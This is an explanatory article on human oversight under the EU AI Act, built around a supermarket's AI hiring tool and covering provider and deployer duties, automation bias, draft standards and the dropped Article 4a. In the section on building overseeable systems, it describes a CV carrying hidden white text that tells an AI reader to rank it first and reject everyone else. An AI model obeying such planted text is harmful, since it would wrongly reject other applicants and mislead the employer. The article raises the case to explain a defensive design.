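# Human oversight in AI regulation: a general principle, a detailed duty for high-risk systems, and a gap for foundation-model providers

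## What does human oversight mean in AI law, and whom can it bind?

In AI law, human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system in use. The idea appears in ethics guidelines, data protection law and, most fully, the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission describes the Act on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Who must make oversight arrangements depends on the system's purpose and on which company supplied which part of it.

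Suppose a supermarket chain has three hundred warehouse jobs to fill and receives nine thousand applications. It buys a recruitment tool from a software firm. The tool reads each CV, compares it with the job description and gives the chain's recruiters a ranked list of applicants. To read the CVs, it uses a language model trained by a large AI developer, which the software firm pays for access. Three companies therefore contribute to each rejection, though the applicant has probably heard only of the supermarket chain.

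The AI developer supplies an AI model, the trained component that produces outputs. Under Recital 97 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The software firm turns the model into a system by adding the upload page, the scoring instructions and the screen that shows the ranking. Because the same model could also translate contracts or write code, the Act classes it as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The European Parliament's 2023 text used the term "foundation model" for roughly the same thing.

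The legal roles follow from this division of labour. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The AI developer supplies a model and the software firm supplies a system, so both are providers. The software firm is also a downstream provider, because its system integrates a model. An AI developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model is a downstream provider too, so one company can hold both roles. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who runs a CV through a similar tool for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

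A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this can happen when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. A legal blog post, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), mentions an employer that creates its own AI agent to sift CVs. That employer would owe a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

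The Act can bind companies based outside the EU. Article 2, in the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* page, covers providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. For example, it covers a recruitment office in London that uses an AI system to rank applicants for jobs at a warehouse in Poland.

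### Oversight of a system and supervision of a company

Article 14 of the Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. In the supermarket's case, that person could be a recruiter who notices that the tool has ranked down everyone with a gap in their employment history, sets the ranking aside, and has the tool switched off until somebody finds out why. Software can help the recruiter, for instance by flagging odd patterns, but it cannot take over the job. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, argues that such help cannot replace the person's own awareness of what the system is doing.

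By contrast, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models. *In Principle* notes that a market surveillance authority can order a company to withdraw a system from the market if the system presents a risk and breaches the Act. Such an order is directed at a company and its product, and no official reads the ranked list before the rejections go out.

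English uses "oversight" for both activities, which causes confusion. A claim that model providers "are subject to oversight" may mean only that the AI Office can ask them for documents, whether or not a person can stop the system that runs on the model.

A company board's oversight of management is different from human oversight of an AI system. The supermarket's directors may ask whether management has dealt with the legal and financial risks of automated hiring, and they may decide how many recruiters the company can afford, which greatly affects whether anyone has time to check the tool. But a director who has never seen the tool and could not halt it at short notice is not exercising human oversight of it.

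### In the loop, on the loop, in command

An expert group set up by the European Commission distinguished three forms of human oversight in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the newsletter In Principle explains them by how much the person takes part. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without someone's active involvement, so a hiring tool rejects no applicant until a recruiter confirms the decision. With a human on the loop, the tool sends the rejections itself while a recruiter monitors it. A human in command decides whether, when and how the company uses the system. In the newsletter's example, a system decides on pay rises, and the person in command leaves the individual decisions alone but checks that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity.

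The boundary between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is vague. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if no decision would be made without them, and on the loop if a decision would be made anyway but they could have prevented or changed it.

This separates arrangements that look almost identical on a screen. One tool rejects an applicant when the recruiter clicks "confirm". Another rejects the applicant after an hour unless the recruiter clicks "cancel". The recruiter may have the same information and the same hour to decide in both cases. But if the recruiter falls ill, the first tool stops rejecting applicants while the second continues.

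Timing also matters for a person on the loop. A recruiter who watches rankings as they appear can intervene in time to help a particular applicant. One who reads the week's logs on Friday can only change what the tool does the following week, unless the company holds its letters until after the review. Baum and Laux add a third possibility, in which someone sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that the tool may never score employment gaps, and revises them in light of what the system does. They think this kind of control may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow, though it cannot correct an individual decision that has already gone wrong.

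### Why approving every output may not be oversight

Of these arrangements, having a human "in the loop" is not always the safest. A recruiter who spends four seconds on each of nine thousand applications can approve every outcome in ten hours, but in practice the tool is making the decisions.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone "systematically prepared" and positioned to monitor a process consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Clicking "approve" meets none of these conditions. On their account, a person who rarely touches the process but can recognize a failure and has the authority to act on it may protect applicants better than one who signs off on every line.

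They go further and hold that oversight is by definition a role on the loop, outside the ordinary chain of decisions. That is a useful way to think about the job, but it is tidier than the statute. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. That is a gate, and it sits in the article on human oversight. (Baum and Laux do say that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms.)

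Baum and Laux's point about conflicting roles holds either way. Employers often rely on the same recruiter to question the ranking and to use it to fill three hundred jobs by the end of the month. Where a company cannot separate the two roles, Baum and Laux suggest a second reviewer, further from the daily work, who looks for patterns across many decisions.

Data protection law has run into the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, it would not apply if a person gave even a token click of approval. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), the court held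 that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company decisively bases its decision about the person on that score. This holds even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

The European Commission similarly says in its draft guidelines on the AI Act that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk. One of its examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The process formally includes human review, but an employer may exclude the applicants with the worst labels before anyone opens their files, and the Commission counts the tool as high-risk. On this reading, the supermarket chain cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter review its system's output. The amount of human involvement can still help show that a tool does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting file formats,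 and so qualifies for an exemption. The guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, resolved that an overseer must have access to all the information relevant to the decision. Even a conscientious recruiter cannot tell whether a candidate's score of 61 is fair without seeing the CV. The Assembly also warned that oversight will not make up for a badly designed system, or for one that the organisation should not have used for the task.

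### Principles and duties

A principle states an aim. A duty names who must do what, and an authority or a court can enforce it.

Recital 27 of the AI Act describes AI systems as tools that work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. It calls for the design and use of AI models to reflect this principle "when possible". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no obligations of their own. Nobody could show that an AI developer had breached this one, because it does not make developers or anyone else responsible for applying it.

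Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). People can argue about how much training is "necessary", but the supermarket chain must still be able to tell an inspector who its overseer is, what training that person received and whether they may overrule the tool.

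Non-binding principles can still influence law. The 2019 ethics guidelines bound nobody, but much of their thinking on oversight ended up in Article 14. Others have remained non-binding. In 2023 the EU institutions issued a declaration on digital rights that called for human oversight of outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, describe it as a political commitment without further legal effect. According to Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators worldwide have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and the EU stands out for choosing binding rules.

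### How the AI Act sorts systems and models

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Parliament adopted its position in 2023, with separate duties for foundation-model providers in an Article 28b, and the final law followed in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The oversight duties in the hiring case are therefore already law but do not yet apply.

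The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next tier down, if the systems meet detailed requirements. Some high-risk systems are regulated products or safety components of them, as in robot-assisted surgery. Others serve listed purposes in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The Commission's standard examples include software that sorts CVs. Some systems are subject to transparency duties, such as a requirement that people be told they are talking to a machine. Most systems fall into none of these classes and face few specific obligations.

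A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a company markets a general-purpose system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. An AI developer's own chatbot could be classed as high-risk this way. The developer would then owe oversight duties as the provider of the system, not as the provider of the underlying model.

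GPAI models have a separate set of rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and pass information to downstream providers, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate their models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

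Human oversight is a detailed duty for high-risk systems, a non-binding principle for other systems, and absent from the listed duties of GPAI model providers. The software firm and the supermarket chain fall under the detailed duty because their tool ranks job applicants. If the firm had used the same model to suggest recipes for unsold vegetables, the Act would not have required either company to arrange oversight, and only the principle in Recital 27 would remain. The AI developer that supplies the model has no oversight duty as a model provider in either case.

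## What must be done to oversee a high-risk AI system?

Because the supermarket chain's hiring tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the software firm to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the chain to appoint those people. Article 13 requires the firm to explain to the chain in writing how it intends the oversight to work. For hiring tools, these duties begin on 2 December 2027.

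### Building a system that people can oversee

Article 14 first requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A software firm must therefore plan for oversight while it develops the product, rather than just writing an oversight policy for the customer afterwards. If a hiring tool shows recruiters only a ranked list, for example, no policy will help them see why an applicant came last.

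According to the explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. They should also include mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to step in. For example, suppose an applicant hides white text in a CV, telling any AI reader to rank it first and reject everyone else. If the language model can only produce scores, and a separate part of the software sends the letters, the trick may spoil one ranking but cannot send out rejections.

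Under the article's second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and accuracy. A firm that knows its tool marks down women must therefore deal with the bias itself before relying on recruiters to catch what remains.

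The firm must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A busy employer could easily treat a score of 50 as a cut-off and never open the files below it, even if the firm sells the tool only as a reading aid. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from a German engineering association, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must verify as part of its own risk management. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures.

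Under the third paragraph, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm might design a screen that puts the CV beside the score, and also tell the chain to have a second recruiter read fifty randomly chosen rejections a week. Either way, the firm must identify the measures before it sells the tool. The opening paragraph still requires a product that people can oversee, which limits how much a firm can leave to the customer by relying on the words "either one or both".

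Article 14 is less about paperwork than the provisions around it are. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations. Of the 12 in Article 14, 8 address a risk specific to AI, such as a missing stop function, compared with under a third of all 87. In Article 13, 14 of the 16 obligations are mainly about documentation. Four AI engineers and researchers from one institution sorted the obligations. They agreed least on which ones concern AI-specific risks, so lawyers might count differently.

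### Five abilities, worked through the hiring tool

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The recruiter must understand the tool's capacities and limits and be able to monitor it for anomalies. Much of this knowledge has to come from the software firm's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents of these instructions, which include the level of accuracy customers can expect, foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. For instance, the firm might have to disclose that the tool misreads scanned CVs and is less accurate for applicants who trained abroad. The firm should also build in a way to spot problems, such as a chart of average scores by week and by warehouse, and the chain has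 to make sure that somebody checks it. If applicants from one town drop to the bottom of the list the day after a software update, the recruiter needs to recognise the anomaly and know whom to contact.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is harder to design for. The firm must enable the recruiter "to remain aware" of it. The simplest response would be a sentence in the manual, but the firm could do better by changing the screen so that the recruiter reads the CV and records a view before the score appears. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis of this provision, mentions slowing decisions down and using prompts to remind people that they are fallible. Both ideas come from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts. Psychologists count tiredness, a heavy workload and not having to answer for bad decisions among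 the causes of automation bias, and only the chain can do much about these.

The recruiter must also be able to interpret the score correctly. A score of 61 could mean that the applicant meets 61% of the listed requirements, ranks above 61% of the other applicants, or has an estimated 61% chance of getting through probation. A recruiter who guesses wrong will misjudge applicants. Article 13 requires the firm to explain the output, where applicable, and to describe any technical aids for interpreting it. A useful screen would show which lines of the CV lowered the score. The chain should train recruiters to check those reasons against the CV, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about the applicant.

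The recruiter must also be free to reject the tool's advice. Article 14 mentions deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. Disregarding a score requires no special software feature, because the recruiter can read the CV and ignore the number. Overriding it requires a control that moves the applicant to the interview list, and reversing a rejection sent yesterday requires a stored record and a way to reopen the application. Small design choices can undermine this freedom. If accepting the ranking takes one click and departing from it takes a written justification, many people will learn to accept it. The chain can also undermine it by making recruiters ask a regional manager before they change anything.

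The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. What is safe depends on the system. A surgical robot that drops its arm when someone cuts the power has not stopped safely. For the hiring tool, a safe state might mean that no letters go out, no applications disappear, and closing dates move back until someone has looked at the queue. The firm has to build the stop procedure. The chain has to decide who may use it, including outside office hours, and how to fill three hundred jobs while the tool is off.

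### Two people to confirm a face

The fifth paragraph requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification. Suppose a football club lawfully uses face recognition to spot banned supporters at its gates. Before the stewards turn away a man the system has matched, at least two suitably trained people with the authority to decide must each compare the images independently. The check loses much of its value if the second person can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

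Recital 73 keeps the burden of verification low. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may operate the system. It could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

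Article 26 still limits how police use such systems on recorded footage. To search for a suspect, they need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone, though a single officer's review might satisfy this last condition.

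### What the employer owes

In one sentence, the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to appoint competent, trained and authorised overseers and to support them. The article does not specify how many overseers are needed, how much training they need or how long they should have for each file. It also protects the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

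How well the supermarket chain can oversee its system depends largely on time. Spending three minutes on each of nine thousand applications would take one recruiter 450 hours, or more than eleven weeks of full-time work. Article 14 does not require a person to read every file, so the chain could have the recruiter study samples and unusual cases instead. "Necessary support" ought to include enough hours to do what the firm's instructions require, but an inspector who thought the chain had allowed too few would have to base the case on that phrase. And if the instructions require little more than a monthly look at a chart, the chain can follow them fully while overseeing very little.

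Laux and Ruschemeier find the division of duties between providers and deployers lopsided, because automation bias occurs on the deployer's side but the Act mentions it only among the provider's requirements. They argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, because the "necessary competence" in Article 26 makes sense only when read with Article 14. The argument is plausible, though it infers a specific duty from a sentence that does not mention bias.

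Article 26 also sets more specific duties. The chain must use the tool according to its instructions and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant, so it can't enter an outdated job description that lists an unnecessary licence as a requirement. If the chain has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the firm and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on staff.

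A public employer would also have to describe its oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services and some users of credit and insurance systems, so it would not cover a private supermarket chain. National governments can impose stricter duties on employers, because Article 2(11), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows rules that are more favourable to workers. A country could, for example, set a minimum time for reviewing decisions about staff.

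### What counts as effective

The Act does not specify how to measure effective oversight, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the standard further. A strict reading requires every high-risk system to support all five abilities, with only the degree varying, while a lenient reading lets a provider drop an ability that makes little sense for its product. The difference hardly matters for a hiring tool, since a stop function should be easy to build, but it matters more for a system that acts in milliseconds, which nobody could interrupt in time.

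In its request for technical standards, the European Commission notes that Article 8 ties these requirements to a system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The requirements can therefore become stricter as the state of the art advances. For example, a plain warning about automation bias may be enough only until better remedies become common.

Awareness of automation bias is especially hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that a provider has not done enough if it only warns the overseer. Because oversight must be effective, the provider is responsible for whether its measures work. In their view, evidence that recruiters over-relied on the tool could count as evidence of a breach.

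The wording supports them only in part. Article 14 requires that the system can be overseen effectively and that the overseer is "enabled" to stay aware, which is more a duty to make oversight possible than to guarantee that it happens. One careless recruiter does not prove that the screen was badly designed, but if most trained recruiters accept obvious mistakes, the firm will struggle to show that it enabled them to do otherwise.

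Proving over-reliance in a particular case would be difficult. A bad rejection could come from automation bias, haste or ordinary poor judgement, and repeating the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. Forty rejections confirmed in two minutes, for example, would suggest over-reliance. But the time stamps are likely to be in the logs, which the chain may be able to delete after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

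The expert would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats its tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The rates are 40% and 30%, and 30 is only 75% of 40, so the tool fails the provider's own test. Yet with such small numbers, inviting one more woman would close the gap, and an overseer might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. Passing the test would not show that the tool was fair either, because the overseer must protect fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed percentages.

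A provider that fears liability for over-reliance might fill the screen with too many warnings about its scores. Recruiters would then overrule good recommendations as well as bad ones, and some applicants would lose interviews they deserved. The Act names only automation bias, although people sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. They would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all the relevant biases, and bind both providers and deployers.

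Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 14, and Article 99 sets fines for failing to do so. According to a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU (2026), a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million. For a large company, the maximum can be higher, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Because so little is settled about how much oversight is enough, authorities will probably find it easiest to start with clear failures, such as a tool that nobody can override or an employer that cannot name its overseer.

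Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision may still count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. If the chain's recruiters are competent, well trained and aware of automation bias, but still follow the ranking 99 times in 100, the chain might comply with Article 26 of the AI Act and still breach the GDPR.

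### The Spanish guide and the draft European standard

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), gives companies more practical detail. It grew out of a pilot "sandbox", a scheme in which companies work through the Act's requirements with officials and advisers. Its most unusual suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether the overseer notices. For example, the tool might give a very low score to an applicant who plainly meets every requirement. The software firm would build the mode, and the chain would use it before launch and in training. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

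Both companies could show the results to an inspector who asks whether recruiters are alert to automation bias. However, recruiters may be more careful in a training session than in the sixth week of a recruitment drive.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions to review. It is wary of reviewing decisions afterwards, because damage to someone's rights may be hard to undo. Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop, and it prescribes a specific form of oversight only for remote biometric identification. AESIA's advice suits its examples, in which a doctor confirms an insulin dose and an official approves a family's benefit. But if one recruiter had to approve decisions on nine thousand CVs, they could easily end up spending four seconds on each.

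Some of the guide's more modest suggestions may be more useful to the supermarket chain. AESIA wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision, which would let anyone with the logs count how often recruiters disagree with the tool. Training should end with an assessment. The system should have a way to switch it off immediately, and the company should have a plan for carrying on without it. The deployer should write down how much autonomy it has given the system and the procedure for that level of autonomy.

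European standards may eventually specify more of what human oversight requires. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but they have a strong incentive to. If the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

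The drafters first put human oversight in a standard called EN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. They have since split the standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page now lists Part 1 as "Logging". In March 2026 Serbia's standards institute recorded a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026)). By the summer that draft, prEN 18229-3, covered only human oversight.

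The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from Germany's standards body, includes practical matters that Article 14 leaves out, such as how fast an overseer has to react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. For biometric systems, it covers how to keep reviewers independent of each other and technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed.

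The part about measures that the provider leaves to the deployer includes a clause on "limitations on residual risk". The drafters apparently want to limit how much risk a software firm can pass on to its customers. The standard will probably do less to clarify the employer's own duty, since DIN says it is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

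DIN published the draft oversight standard on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC had been trying to speed up the standards since October 2025, when they called for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC (2025)). The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that they also agreed to publish drafts without a formal final vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive. A companion standard on quality management has moved faster, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Providers can take ideas from the oversight standard while it is still a draft, but following it does not yet give them a presumption of conformity.

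### When the duties begin

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The deployer's duties follow the same timetable (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

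The Commission could narrow the oversight duty for some products before the duty applies. In a recital of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where EU product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must name the products and requirements concerned, and may not lower the overall level of protection.

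Until December 2027, the supermarket chain has no duties under Article 26 and the software firm has none under Article 14. Both already have a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus weakened it from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support its development. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool this winter has to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

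## Why is oversight only a stated principle for other AI systems?

If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool that suggests recipes for unsold vegetables, neither company has to arrange human oversight, because the EU's binding duties apply to a list of risky uses that doesn't include recipes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an Article 4a that would have stated the principle of human oversight for every AI system. The final law omits that article and keeps most of its wording on oversight only in a recital.

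### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

The wording comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group derived seven requirements from four principles, such as respect for human autonomy. The first requirement was human agency and oversight. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, notes that the group included in this requirement informed decisions, a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and mechanisms for oversight. The law already contained versions of all three, especially for personal data.

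In 2020 the group turned its requirements into a questionnaire for companies to assess themselves. Mantelero objects that a checklist reduces ethics to risk control, when a company should first ask whether the people affected would accept the system at all. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, also criticized the guidelines in a newspaper article titled "Ethics washing made in Europe".

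The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had an article on human oversight for high-risk systems only, and no general principles. The Parliament added the principles two years later in a package of amendments, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page. Because the vote covered the whole package, it is weak evidence of how strongly members felt about the principles.

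### What Article 4a would have required

In the text published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), Article 4a applied to "all operators" under the Act, including companies that only use AI systems. Operators had to make "their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems and foundation models in line with six principles. The Parliament took these from the expert group's list, leaving out only accountability.

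Under Article 4a's definition of human agency and oversight, an AI system must be a tool that serves people, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that "can be appropriately controlled and overseen by humans". An inspector could hardly check whether a system serves people. The part about control is more concrete, but it only requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they do so. A supermarket's recipe tool with an off switch might meet it even if nobody at the supermarket had ever looked at a recipe. Article 4a did not require anyone to appoint an overseer, whereas Article 26 now requires this for high-risk systems.

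"Best efforts" is a standard for conduct, not results. If the tool had recommended undercooked kidney beans, which are poisonous, an authority would have had to ask what the chain had done beforehand, such as whether it had tested the recipes, whether it could block one, and whether anybody read the complaints. A start-up with two employees could presumably have met the standard by doing less than a multinational.

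The article's second paragraph weakened these principles. Companies would comply with them by meeting the detailed requirements for high-risk systems and, for foundation models, those in the Parliament's separate article. For AI systems in general, companies could apply the principles through transparency rules, technical standards or voluntary codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

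Lawyers could have read that clause in two ways. On a narrow reading, it only prevented the voluntary codes from becoming compulsory, and a company that had made no effort would still have breached the article. The broad reading was that Article 4a created no duty that did not already exist elsewhere in the Act. The narrow reading gives some effect to the word "shall" in the opening sentence, but a company facing a fine would have had a good argument for the broad one. So even if Article 4a had become law, it might have been unenforceable against the maker of a recipe tool.

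The oversight principle could have had more influence through technical standards. The Commission and the AI Office would have had to include the principles in their requests for standards and their technical guidance, where engineers look for instructions. But the standards bodies would have had to treat the principles as objectives only when writing standards for high-risk systems.

### What survived

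Recital 27 of the EU AI Act keeps the definition of human agency and oversight nearly word for word, but now presents it as what the expert group meant instead of something operators "shall" do. The recital restores accountability, bringing the number of principles to seven, and describes them as non-binding. It drops the "best efforts" standard and only encourages industry, universities, civil society and standards bodies to take the principles into account when developing voluntary standards and good practices.

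Recital 27 also wants the principles to serve as a basis for codes of conduct, which Article 95 covers. Under that article, the AI Office and national governments encourage companies to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems voluntarily. A company can write a code alone or through a trade association. A code can also draw on the 2019 guidelines, with clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. (These codes are separate from the Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models.)

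The software firm could therefore promise that its recipe tool will meet every requirement of Article 14, and no authority could fine it under the AI Act for breaking the promise. Advertising the promise to consumers and then breaking it might be a misleading practice under EU consumer law, but a firm can avoid that risk by making no promise.

The texts of 2023 and 2024, including Recital 27, don't explain why Article 4a disappeared, and negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, worked out the final law in closed meetings. A plausible guess is that moving the principles to a recital was a smaller concession for the Parliament than giving ground on face recognition or foundation models, because its article already disclaimed new obligations. This guess rests on the wording, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

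The Digital Omnibus has since reused the number Article 4a for an unrelated provision that lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

### Why the detailed duties stop at high-risk systems

Cost is the most obvious reason. When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Extending the requirements to every application would then have multiplied the number of systems covered by roughly seven to twenty. The Commission also estimated that the staff time spent on human oversight would cost users of high-risk systems roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A hospital can justify that for software that helps to diagnose cancer, but it might be more than a recipe tool is worth. Both estimates are rough guides because they were made before chatbots became common in offices, and lawmakers later changed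 the list of high-risk uses.

The same concern for proportionality shaped the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission points out in its 2026 draft guidelines that only specific uses within the eight listed areas count as high-risk, so most systems even in those areas do not.

Cost is a good reason not to apply Article 14 to every AI system, but a weaker reason to reject a short duty that grows with the risk. For the recipe tool, best efforts might have meant an off switch and an employee who reads complaints.

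However, the EU has tried one light duty on nearly every company that makes or uses AI, which concerns their staff's AI literacy. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that they relaxed this duty partly because it created an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They cite data but give no figures. Still, a vague duty can be expensive even when it demands little, because a cautious company may pay a lawyer to find out what it requires.

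The Act's origins in product-safety law also favoured a list of uses. Under such law, a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose, and answers for the result. Oversight fits this scheme quite well because designing it requires knowing how the system will be used. For example, the overseer of a hiring tool needs to see the CV beside the score, while the overseer of an insulin pump needs a way to stop the next dose.

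The scheme works less well when a product has no particular use, or when the provider can choose how to describe it. The European Commission tries to limit evasion in the draft guidelines, under which terms of service that rule out high-risk uses are not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses. For example, the software firm could not rely on such a disclaimer if its demonstration video showed its "general document assistant" ranking job applicants.

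Mantelero has a more basic complaint about treating AI like an industrial product. The GDPR starts from principles, such as collecting no more personal data than necessary, and applies them to every organisation that handles such data. It also requires each organisation to assess the risks of its own operations. In Mantelero's view, the AI Act focuses mostly on making the risks of certain systems acceptable. It offers developers few guiding principles and leaves little room for asking whether an AI system is a suitable solution in the first place.

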